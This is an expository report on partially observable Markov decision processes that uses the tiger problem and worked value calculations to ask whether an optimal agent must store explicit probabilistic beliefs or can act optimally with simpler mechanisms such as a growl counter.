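# Must an optimal agent hold probabilistic beliefs? Belief and behaviour in partially observable decision problems

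## The model, and the three places where probabilities can sit

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it cannot fully see. At each step the agent acts, the state of the world changes partly by chance, and the agent receives a signal that usually gives only partial information about the new state. Each action brings a reward that depends on the state and can be positive or negative. The agent's task is to accumulate high reward over the long run.

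The model comes from operations research. AI researchers adopted it in the 1990s for planning problems, and roboticists now use it widely. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the example of a driverless car that wants to cross a junction without traffic lights as fast as possible. Slowing down delays the car at first, but it lets the car find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend to do, so it may get across sooner.

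In the textbook solution, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses it to choose actions. But the theory ranks agents by expected reward, which depends on what they do. This raises the question of whether every optimal agent must hold probabilistic beliefs, or whether one could do equally well without keeping such a distribution. The answer depends on what "holding a belief" means, so the term needs a careful definition first.

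### The parts of the model

A Markov decision process models the simpler case, in which the agent sees the full state. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action.

In a POMDP, the agent does not see the state directly. Instead, it receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$, where $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the state it led to. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building. To the robot, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. It may have a perfect map and still not know which floor it is on.

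The last two parts of the model are a starting distribution $b_0$, which gives the probability of each state before anything has happened, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor multiplies a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, which keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that it can also be read as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the run then lasts twenty steps on average, and a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

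The standard small example is the tiger problem. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced it in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), and Kaelbling and colleagues later gave the full rules. An agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely at the start. The agent can open either door or listen, which carries a small penalty.

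| Action | Reward if the tiger is left | Reward if the tiger is right | What the agent hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | the tiger's true side with probability 0.85, the wrong side with probability 0.15 |
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 | either side with probability 0.5 |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 | either side with probability 0.5 |

Listening does not move the tiger. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset and it is equally likely to be behind either door, so what the agent had learned no longer helps. The sound that follows carries no information about where the tiger is. The game then continues forever. The 1994 version used a discount factor of 0.75. This report uses 0.95, which comes from a variant in *POMDP Example Domains*, Anthony Cassandra's online collection of problem files.

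### History, policy, value

The agent's history at step $t$ is everything it has done and observed so far, $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each possible history, $\pi(a \mid h)$. For example, one policy for the tiger problem is to open the door away from the sound if the last action was to listen, and to listen otherwise. This is a bad policy, for reasons given shortly.

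Once someone has fixed a policy, every possible course of events has a definite probability. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the probability out as a product for the case where the agent sees the state. With hidden states the product gains a factor for the observations, and the policy has to condition on the history:

$$P(s_1,a_1,o_1,s_2,\dots,s_{n+1}) = b_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\; O(o_t \mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

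The value of the policy is the average, under these probabilities, of the discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and an agent is optimal if its policy is. Several policies may be optimal, as Lauri and colleagues point out, but they all have the same value. The average uses the environment's probabilities, so any mistaken opinions the agent has about the tiger affect its value only through the doors it opens.

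### Policies and machines

Kaelbling and colleagues define a policy as "a description of the behavior of an agent", but a few pages later they split the agent into two components, a state estimator that computes the belief and a "policy" that turns the belief into an action. Both uses appear throughout the literature. The second answers the question about beliefs by definition, because a policy that takes a probability distribution as its input can only belong to an agent that has beliefs. From here on, "policy" therefore means what the agent does after each history, regardless of how it works internally.

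We call the agent's internal mechanism a machine. It consists of a set of internal states with a starting state, an update rule that takes the current internal state, the latest action and the latest observation to a new internal state, and an output rule that picks an action based on the internal state. In symbols, $m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, a_t, o_t)$ and $a_t = \omega(m_t)$, where either rule may be random. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, use this format and call $m_t$ the agent state. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a similar format from the theory of computation, the stochastic Moore machine, whose updates may be random but whose output is a fixed function of its internal state. They note that this format is general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

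As a first example, we can write the bad tiger policy as a machine with three internal states, labelled *ready*, *left* and *right*. In *ready* it listens, then moves to *left* or *right* to match the sound. In *left* it opens the right door, in *right* it opens the left door, and from either it returns to *ready* whatever it hears. The machine reproduces the policy because starting in *ready* and applying the update rule along any history gives the current state, which determines the action.

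A different machine stores two probabilities, one that the tiger is on the left and one that it is on the right. It starts at (0.5, 0.5) and updates them by Bayes' rule. It listens when they are equal and otherwise opens the door less likely to hide the tiger. It acts exactly as the three-label machine does after every possible history. Many machines can therefore produce the same policy, so the question of what an agent stores is separate from the question of what its policy is.

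### Where the probabilities are

The numbers 0.85 and 0.5 in the tiger problem describe the environment. The first is the probability that the sound comes from the tiger's true side, and the second is the probability that the tiger is placed on a given side. Neither depends on the agent, and a modeller has to specify both before introducing one.

Probabilities also turn up in the work of whoever evaluates policies. Take the three-label machine, and let $V$ be its value when it stands in *ready*. By symmetry it does not matter where the tiger is. The machine pays 1 to listen. One step later it opens a door, which is the right choice with probability 0.85, for an average of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. One step after that it is back in *ready* with a newly placed tiger. Hence

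$$V = -1 + 0.95 \times (-6.5) + 0.95^2\, V, \qquad V \approx -73.6.$$

For comparison, a machine that only listens has a value of $-1/0.05 = -20$, and one that always opens the left door averages −45 a step, which gives a value of −900. A machine that listens once and then acts on what it heard does worse than one that never opens a door.

The calculation used many probabilities, but the machine stores none of them, only one of three labels. The calculation followed each possible state of the world forward together with the machine's internal state and took averages, without needing Bayes' rule. Sinha and Mahajan give the general formula for doing this with any machine that has fixed rules. Kaelbling and colleagues value a finite plan similarly. They compute its expected reward from each possible starting state, using only the transition and observation probabilities, and bring in a distribution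 over starting states only at the end.

Sinha and Mahajan describe a method for choosing good decision rules in which the designer tracks the joint distribution of the world's state and the agent's state, $\xi_t(s,m)$. For the three-label machine, after the first listen, this distribution gives probability 0.425 to "tiger left, label *left*" and 0.075 to "tiger left, label *right*", with the mirror image for a tiger on the right. They say the distribution can be viewed as the designer's "belief" (their quotation marks). The designer sees no observations, so the distribution is the same in every run. That would be strange for an agent's belief about the tiger, which ought to depend on what the agent has just heard.

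And then there is the agent. In the diagram that Lauri and colleagues draw of a single step, the belief sits inside the dashed box that marks the agent, and an observation comes in to update it. For Kaelbling and colleagues the distribution encodes the agent's "subjective probability" about the state of the world. Cassandra and colleagues introduce it as a kind of internal state for the agent. Only probabilities here, in the mechanism that does the acting, are candidates for being what the agent believes. (An agent that randomises its actions also has a probability inside it, but a coin is not an opinion about the tiger.)

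These probabilities are easy to confuse because the usual assumptions make them equal. The textbook treatment assumes that the agent has a complete and correct model of the environment, and Wei likewise assumes for planning that the agent knows the whole specification of the problem. The agent's belief then matches the true probability of each state given the history, which is also what an outside analyst with the same information would compute.

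Where future rewards are evaluated can also depend on the algorithm. Lauri and colleagues distinguish offline methods, which compute a policy before the agent starts, from online methods, which alternate between planning and acting. With an online method, the running agent does the evaluation, including the probability calculations. With an offline method, the designer can do it once in advance, and what the agent must then store depends on the form of the policy. The agent may still need a belief to look up its action, or, as Cassandra and colleagues found for some problems, it may need only a small graph and its current position in it.

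### Explicit, encoded and attributed beliefs

Even for probabilities inside the agent, "the agent believes" can mean three things.

An explicit belief is a probability distribution that the machine stores and computes with as such. The two-number tiger machine has one. To find out whether a machine has an explicit belief, we have to look at how it works, much as we would read a program to see whether it keeps a running total.

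An encoded belief is a distribution that someone can compute from the machine's internal state by a fixed map. The three-label machine has no explicit belief, but if we map *ready* to (0.5, 0.5), *left* to (0.85, 0.15) and *right* to (0.15, 0.85), the result is always the correct probability of the tiger's position given everything the machine has observed. Biehl and Virgo make nearly the same distinction when they separate machines whose states are beliefs from machines whose states only parameterize them. Anyone can assign numbers to three labels, so the map must always give the correct posterior distribution (the probabilities of the hidden states given the history). A tape recorder that stores every action and sound meets even this condition, because the posterior is a function of the history, but nobody would say that the recorder has a view about the tiger. Encoding becomes informative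 when the machine discards part of the history, because it could then have lost the information needed to compute the posterior.

An attributed belief is a distribution that an observer assigns to the agent to explain its internal states or behaviour. The observer relies on a model of the world, which need not be the true one. Suppose an observer of the three-label machine assumes that the agent believes its hearing is right 99 times in 100. The label *left* then stands for a 99% conviction that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door at once gives an average reward of 8.9. The fee and delay of listening again would outweigh any gain. The machine's behaviour is therefore optimal for an agent that greatly overestimates the accuracy of its hearing, although the same behaviour is still worth −73.6 in the real environment.

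In Biehl and Virgo's account, the hidden states and rewards are part of an observer's interpretation and need to exist only mathematically. They ask whether the beliefs the observer ascribes to the agent change consistently with Bayes' rule, and whether the agent's actions are optimal given those beliefs. An agent can pass both tests with a wrong model of its surroundings. The updating of the three labels fits a hearing accuracy of 0.85 as well as it fits 0.99, but the actions look sensible only at 0.99.

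"Must an optimal agent have beliefs?" is three questions, because beliefs can be explicit, encoded or attributed. For explicit beliefs, the question is whether every machine that achieves the best possible value stores a distribution and calculates with it. One working counterexample would show that the answer is no. For encoded beliefs, the question is whether every such machine must retain enough information to recover the posterior, and the answer could well differ from one decision problem to the next. For attributed beliefs, the question concerns the observer more than the agent. It is whether some assignment of beliefs always fits an optimal agent, and whether the evidence ever forces the observer to choose one assignment over its rivals.

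## What the belief state does, and what the classical theorem proves

The textbook agent has an explicit belief, and a classical theorem guarantees that an agent built this way can do as well as any other. It does not follow that an optimal agent must be built this way, which is a much stronger claim.

### The update

Suppose the agent's belief is $b$, it takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Before the observation arrives, the probability of having landed in state $s'$ is $\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$, which adds up all the ways of getting there. Multiplying by $O(o \mid s',a)$ gives the probability of landing in $s'$ and also observing $o$. Adding these products over every possible $s'$ gives the overall probability of the observation:

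$$P(o \mid b,a) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s',a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The new belief is each state's share of that total:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with a prediction step in front of it. We can write the whole operation as $b' = \tau(b,a,o)$.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that runs into a wall stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three identical squares. It moves east and does not see the goal.

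The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four squares. Since the robot did not see the goal, the third probability becomes zero. Dividing the others by their sum, 0.667, gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is about 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has seen only blank squares, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because from the second square it would probably have walked into the goal.

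The tiger problem is simpler because listening leaves the tiger where it is. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. Growls from opposite sides therefore cancel, and the belief depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than the other since it last opened a door. A lead of zero, one, two or three growls gives that side a probability of 0.5, 0.85, 0.970 or 0.995. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5.

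### Why the rest of the history adds nothing

The agent's history grows with every step, and the belief state replaces it with a fixed-length list of numbers. This loses nothing that matters for reward. Sinha and Mahajan give three reasons: the belief state is enough to evaluate the reward at each step, it can be updated recursively, and it does not depend on the agent's strategy.

The expected immediate reward of an action is an average over the states the world might be in, weighted by their probabilities given the history. Those probabilities are the belief, so the expected reward is

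$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

The update formula computes the new belief from the old belief, the latest action, the latest observation and the fixed probabilities of the environment. The formula for $P(o \mid b,a)$ uses only the belief, the action and those probabilities. An agent that knows its belief can therefore work out how likely each next observation is and what it would believe after each one, without going back to the history.

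The posterior is also independent of the policy, but this is less obvious because the probability of a sequence of states, actions and observations includes a factor $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ for every action. The *Introduction* to POMDPs in Aditya Mahajan's online course notes gives the proof. The posterior probability of a state is the total probability of all state sequences that end there and fit the history, divided by the total probability of all state sequences that fit. The policy's factors depend only on the history, which is the same in every term, so they cancel.

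A cautious agent and a reckless one that have both listened twice and heard two growls from the left should therefore both assign probability 0.970 to the left, regardless of how they would have acted after other sounds. Without this result, the meaning of a belief would depend on the policy that led to it, and nobody could choose the best way to continue from a belief without also fixing that earlier policy. The proof requires perfect recall. If the agent had forgotten part of its history, the sums would combine terms from different histories, and the policy's factors would no longer cancel.

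A cruder summary can fail. Kaelbling and colleagues consider storing only the most probable state and reject it as insufficient in general, because an agent also has to take account of how uncertain it is. The tiger problem shows the difficulty. With a lead of one growl or two growls on the left, the most probable state is "tiger left", but the agent should listen again in the one case and open the right door in the other. (Some summaries other than the belief do lose nothing, and they can be simpler.)

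### A decision problem whose states are beliefs

The agent always knows its own belief, even though it cannot see the state of the world, so we can turn the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same, the reward is $\rho(b,a)$, and action $a$ leads from $b$ to $\tau(b,a,o)$ with probability $P(o \mid b,a)$. If several observations lead to the same new belief, we add their probabilities.

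Kaelbling and colleagues find it odd that the agent seems to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states." They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model, so the belief gives the true probabilities and $\rho$ is the true expected reward. The worry is justified for an agent with a wrong model, such as the one that assumes its hearing is 99% accurate.

The best attainable value from each belief satisfies the Bellman equation:

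$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big)\Big]$$

The value of a belief is the value of the best action at that belief, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next belief. Any action that achieves this maximum is optimal. The equation accounts for gathering information without a separate rule. Listening has a low $\rho$, and any benefit comes from the better beliefs it leads to.

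The classical theorem is that, in a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, and a discount factor below 1, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief state. This policy can be deterministic and use the same rule from beliefs to actions at every step.

The proof works backwards from the end of a finite problem. With one step left, the value of an action after history $h$ is $\rho(b,a)$, where $b$ is the belief after $h$, so two histories with the same belief give each action the same value. Now suppose that the best value with $n-1$ steps left depends only on the belief, and call it $V_{n-1}$. With $n$ steps left, the value of taking $a$ and then continuing as well as possible is

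$$\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big).$$

Again the history enters only through $b$, so all histories that share a belief have the same set of best actions. Choosing one action from that set for each belief gives the required policy. For the endless problem, we let $n$ grow. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the rewards after step $n$ change the total by at most $\gamma^n R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero.

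This argument compares the belief-based policy with every alternative, including policies that use the full history in complicated ways and policies that randomise. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent with perfect recall loses nothing by acting deterministically.

Zhang and Zhang (2001), in *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration*, trace the idea of summarising the history by a distribution over states to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), who brought this work from operations research to AI researchers, also cite Åström for the reduction to a problem over beliefs. Others extended the reduction beyond finite models. Rhenius (1974), in *Incomplete Information in Markovian Decision Models*, gave a version for fairly general sets of states, and Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision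 model with incomplete information*, covered Borel state and action spaces, which include continuous ones.

### The shape of the value function

There are infinitely many beliefs, so nobody can solve the Bellman equation by filling in a table. The problem is manageable because $V_n$, the best value with $n$ steps left, is piecewise linear and convex in the state probabilities. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* and used it to build an algorithm.

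Kaelbling and colleagues explain the result with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan for $n$ steps: a first action, then a branch for each observation with the next action on it, and so on. For a given tree $p$, let $\alpha_p(s)$ be its expected reward if the world starts in state $s$. An agent with belief $b$ that follows the tree expects $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$, which is linear in $b$. The agent can choose the best tree for its belief, so

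$$V_n(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s).$$

There are finitely many trees. With two possible states, the value of each tree is a straight line when graphed against belief, and $V_n$ is the value of the highest line at each belief. The graph of $V_n$ therefore consists of straight segments and bends upward.

With one step left in the tiger problem, let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening is worth $-1$ whatever $b$ is, opening the left door is worth $10 - 110b$, and opening the right door is worth $110b - 100$. Opening the left door is at least as good as listening when $b \le 0.1$, and opening the right door is when $b \ge 0.9$, so the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is.

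There are 27 trees with two steps left, but Kaelbling and colleagues, assuming no discounting, find that only five are needed, and all five start with listening. Opening a door would reset the tiger's position and leave the agent with one step and no idea where the tiger is, so the agent would do better to listen first and use what it hears. It would do equally well by opening first only if it were already certain where the tiger was. With three steps left, the best plan still always starts with listening, but with four or more, the agent should open a door at once for some beliefs.

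Because $V_n$ is convex, free information cannot make an agent worse off on average. Suppose an agent with belief $b$ is about to receive a free signal that will move it to one of two beliefs. Weighted by their probabilities, the two beliefs average to $b$, so by convexity the same weighted average of their values is at least $V_n(b)$. This is because the agent could always ignore the signal and follow its old plan. The agent can still be worse off after a particular signal, and if it has to give up reward to get information, it may lose more than the information is worth.

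With an infinite horizon, the value function remains convex but may need infinitely many linear pieces. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, for which finitely many pieces are enough. The tiger problem has an optimal policy in this class.

### Solving the tiger problem

We can solve the endless tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95 by hand. As before, when one side leads by one growl, opening the other door brings an average immediate reward of $-6.5$. At a lead of two, where the belief is 0.970, it brings about $+6.68$. A natural candidate policy is therefore to listen until the lead reaches two and then open that door.

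Let $V_0$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the candidate's values at leads of zero, one and two. From a lead of one, the next growl comes from the same side with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and otherwise the lead returns to zero. This gives

$$V_0 = -1 + 0.95\,V_1$$
$$V_1 = -1 + 0.95\,(0.745\,V_2 + 0.255\,V_0)$$
$$V_2 = 6.68 + 0.95\,V_0$$

with the solution $V_0 \approx 19.37$, $V_1 \approx 21.44$ and $V_2 \approx 25.08$.

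To check that no other policy is better, we compare the two sensible actions at each lead, assuming that the agent follows the candidate rule afterwards:

| Lead in growls | Belief in that side | Value of listening | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 19.37 | −26.60 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 21.44 | 11.90 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 24.38 | 25.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 25.41 | 27.80 |

The choice between opening a door and listening again is closest at a lead of two. A growl from the other side would bring the lead back to one and stop the agent from opening what might be the wrong door. But such a growl is unlikely enough that the fee and the delay outweigh the benefit of listening for it. At a lead of three or more, one more growl cannot change the agent's decision, so the fee would be wasted. The candidate therefore satisfies the Bellman equation at every belief the agent can reach from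 the start, and it is optimal.

Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm found the same rule, which is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. The agent listens about 2.7 times per door on average and meets the tiger about 3% of the time. This rule has a value of 19.4, compared with −20 for never opening a door and −73.6 for opening after a single growl. When they reduced the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent had to wait for a lead of five growls instead of two.

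### What does not follow

The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy depends on the belief alone, but other optimal policies may depend on more. According to Mahajan's *Introduction*, a policy for a finite problem is optimal exactly when it picks one of the best actions after every history. When two actions tie for best, the policy can use any rule to choose between them, including one that depends on the time step.

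We can create a tie in the tiger problem by raising the penalty for opening the tiger's door from 100 to about 122.9. An agent with a lead of two growls then does equally well by opening a door or by listening once more. One optimal policy, with a value of about 15.8, opens a door at a lead of two during the first thousand steps and waits for a lead of three after that. At a lead of two, it opens a door at step 10 but listens at step 2,000, although its belief is exactly the same, so its actions do not depend only on its belief about the tiger.

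A tie like this needs a finely tuned penalty, but ties can also come from the structure of a problem. If listening with either ear gives the same reward and accuracy, the agent can switch ears on any schedule without reducing its expected reward.

Even without ties, an optimal policy can depart from the belief-based rule. The value of a policy from the start depends only on histories that the policy can produce. In the original tiger problem, the optimal agent never opens a door at step 1. An optimal policy can therefore prescribe any actions, however bad, after a door is opened at step 1, even though the belief at that point is 0.5, the same as at the start. If there is a single best action at every belief the agent can reach, then every optimal policy must follow the belief-based rule on the histories that can occur.

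Even then, the agent need not store the belief. The theorem describes how actions relate to histories, and any mechanism that produces the right relation will do. In the tiger problem, the agent can keep a tally that goes up by one for a growl on the left and down by one for a growl on the right. It opens a door when the tally reaches 2 or −2, then resets the tally to zero. Kaelbling and colleagues extract a graph of this kind from the belief-based solution and note that it selects actions "without any explicit representation of the belief state". The tally still encodes the belief, since a fixed map takes tallies of 0, 1 and 2 to probabilities of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. But the agent does no arithmetic with probabilities, although its designer may have done so.

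### The price of an exact solution

The theorem reduces the problem to one we know how to state, but solving it can take an enormous amount of computation because the number of policy trees grows so quickly with the number of steps. The tiger problem has 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Good algorithms discard most of these trees early, but as far as anyone can tell, some problems are intractable even with these methods.

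*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares problems in which the agent sees the state with problems in which it does not. When the agent sees the state, a computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observation over a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe such problems have no polynomial-time solution, although nobody has proved it.

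The result is about the worst case, so it does not mean every POMDP is hard. It also allows policies of any form. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) showed that if the search covers only policies with a small description, the problem falls into a different class, NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which is still very hard. Even calculating the value of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. So giving up explicit beliefs does not remove the difficulty, because even if a tally is trivial to run, someone still has to find the optimal one.

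Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same is true of whether a policy's total reward can exceed a threshold, with or without discounting.

This result is consistent with the fact that value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, can approximate the optimal discounted value as closely as we like. Zhang and Zhang give a stopping rule that guarantees a policy within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Approximation still cannot settle every threshold question. If the optimal value is above the threshold, a close enough approximation will show it, but if the two are exactly equal, no approximation will decide the question, however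 close it is.

An approximation can also take too long to compute. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, shows that for some kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of optimal. For other kinds, a fast algorithm could do so only if complexity classes that researchers believe to be different were the same. In practice, approximation can still help. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, but with an approximate method they obtained what they considered a very good solution to a hallway navigation problem with 89 states.

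## Why optimality depends on behaviour alone

In the tiger problem, a tally of growls can replace a probability distribution without any loss of reward. Every POMDP allows some replacement of this kind, because of how the theory defines value. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's value depends only on how probable each possible course of events is.
2. The agent affects those probabilities only through the probability it gives to each action after each history.
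3. Machines that share a policy give each action the same probability after each history.

Machines with the same policy therefore have the same value. If one of them is optimal, so are all the others, whatever they store.

### From courses of events to value

The first premise restates the definition of value, which averages the discounted rewards over all possible runs. It would still hold if the criterion were instead the chance of never meeting the tiger, because the probabilities of the runs also determine that chance.

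For the second premise, we can sort the product that gives the probability of a finite run $\tau$ into two factors:

$$P(\tau) = \underbrace{b_0(s_1)\prod_{t} T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,O(o_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)}_{\text{environment}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{agent}}$$

The environment's factor is the same for every agent. The agent's factor contains only its action probabilities.

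The third premise is obvious for a machine with fixed rules, because the history determines its internal state and the internal state determines its action. A machine that randomises needs one more step, since the same history can leave it in different internal states on different runs. If $P(m \mid h)$ is the probability that it is in state $m$ after history $h$, then

$$\pi(a\mid h) = \sum_m P(m\mid h)\,\omega(a\mid m).$$

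Multiplying these probabilities over the steps of a run gives the chance that the machine produces exactly those actions in response to those observations, and the internal states no longer appear in the result.

Russell and Subramanian build the same idea into their definitions in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They separate an agent's program from its "agent function", the mapping from everything the agent has perceived to what it does next, and they define the value of a program as the value of the function it implements. "What counts in the first instance is what it does," they write, "not necessarily what it thinks". They also treat the utility function as external to the agent, which need not represent it. Even slow thinking matters only through its effect on behaviour, as when a chess program finds the best move too late to play it.

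The second premise excludes worlds in which the rewards or transitions depend on $m$. This would happen if an inspector opened the machine and paid a bonus for every probability inside, or if a rival predicted the agent's moves by reading its program. The split into two factors would then fail. A POMDP doesn't allow this dependence, because its rewards and transitions depend only on the state of the world and the action. It can still reward an agent for announcing accurate forecasts, because an announcement is an action. A machine that reads its forecasts off a list then gets the same reward as one that computes the same forecasts.

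### Three machines with one policy

Here are three machines that follow the optimal policy for the tiger problem, which waits for a lead of two growls.

The Bayesian updater stores the probability that the tiger is on the left and updates it after every sound. It opens the right door when this probability rises above 0.95, opens the left door when it falls below 0.05, and otherwise listens.

The counter is the tally of growls already described, with five internal states from −2 to 2.

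The lookup table stores every sound in order and, without counting or calculating anything, looks up the whole sequence in a list that gives an action for each possible sequence.

Suppose the agent hears left, right, left, left:

| Step | Sounds so far | Updater's belief in "left" | Counter | Action of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0 | listen |
| 2 | left | 0.85 | 1 | listen |
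| 3 | left, right | 0.5 | 0 | listen |
| 4 | left, right, left | 0.85 | 1 | listen |
| 5 | left, right, left, left | 0.970 | 2 | open the right door |
| 6 | the same, then either sound | 0.5 | 0 | listen |

They agree after every other sequence too, so all three have a value of 19.4.

Standard software also produces the counter. The tiger problem's solution is a graph with five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door, in the R-universe documentation of an R package for solving POMDPs. The same policy is still optimal in that example, though it is worth only 1.93 because the discount factor is 0.75.

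The updater's cut-off of 0.95 is arbitrary. While it is listening, its belief in the likelier side is 0.5 with no lead, 0.85 with a lead of one and 0.970 with a lead of two, so any cut-off between 0.85 and 0.970 gives the same actions. *Convex Is Back* (2025), which trains small neural networks on the tiger problem, describes the optimal solution as a belief threshold of this sort. But it tests whether a network is optimal by comparing its policy with the optimal policy graph, so networks can pass without sharing a threshold.

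The lookup table grows with time. By step $t$ the agent has heard $t-1$ sounds, each from the left or the right, so that step needs $2^{t-1}$ entries and the first $n$ steps together need $2^n - 1$. Twenty steps need 1,048,575 entries, which would fit in about 260 kilobytes, and a hundred steps need about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. These figures include only histories that the policy can produce. A table that also covered every action the agent might have taken would have six possibilities for each past step instead of two, and would need about 730 trillion entries for the first twenty steps.

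For the endless game the table is infinite, but a finite one can come close to the optimum. Suppose a table plays optimally for $n$ steps and then listens forever. Listening forever is worth −20, and the agent's best position, in which it is certain where the tiger is, has a value of 28.4. The table therefore loses at most $0.95^n \times 48.4$. By this bound, 166 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of the optimum, though the table would need some $10^{50}$ entries. The five-state counter achieves the optimum exactly. Nobody could build the larger tables because they need too much memory, but the definition of value does not take memory into account.

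### Wrong beliefs with the right behaviour, and the reverse

The updater and the counter both suit a hearing accuracy of 85%. Suppose the true accuracy is 90%. From a lead of one, the next growl comes from the same side with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. At a lead of two, that side hides the tiger with probability $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$, so opening the other door brings 8.66 on average. The values at leads of zero, one and two now satisfy

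$$V_0 = -1 + 0.95\,V_1$$
$$V_1 = -1 + 0.95\,(0.82\,V_2 + 0.18\,V_0)$$
$$V_2 = 8.66 + 0.95\,V_0$$

which gives $V_0 \approx 33.1$, $V_1 \approx 35.9$ and $V_2 \approx 40.1$. At a lead of one, opening a door would be worth only 30.5. At a lead of two, listening again would be worth 37.7. The counter is therefore optimal here as well.

An updater whose model is not corrected for this environment still assumes 85%. When it opens a door, it assigns a probability of 0.970 to the tiger being behind the other door, but the correct probability is 0.988. Its beliefs about the tiger are wrong whenever the lead is not zero. It is still optimal, because it acts exactly as the counter does.

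Repeating the calculation for other accuracies shows that the counter is optimal from about 84% to 96%. An agent can therefore be wrong about its accuracy and still behave optimally, as long as the believed and true figures are both in this range and it plans well from its belief. Just below the range the agent should wait for a lead of three, and above it the agent should open a door after a single growl, as the agent that trusted its hearing at 99% did.

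Below the range, the same counter can do great damage:

| True hearing accuracy | Correct probability for the favoured side at a lead of two | Value of the counter | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.988 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| 85% | 0.970 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 60% | 0.692 | −108.6 | −17.8 |

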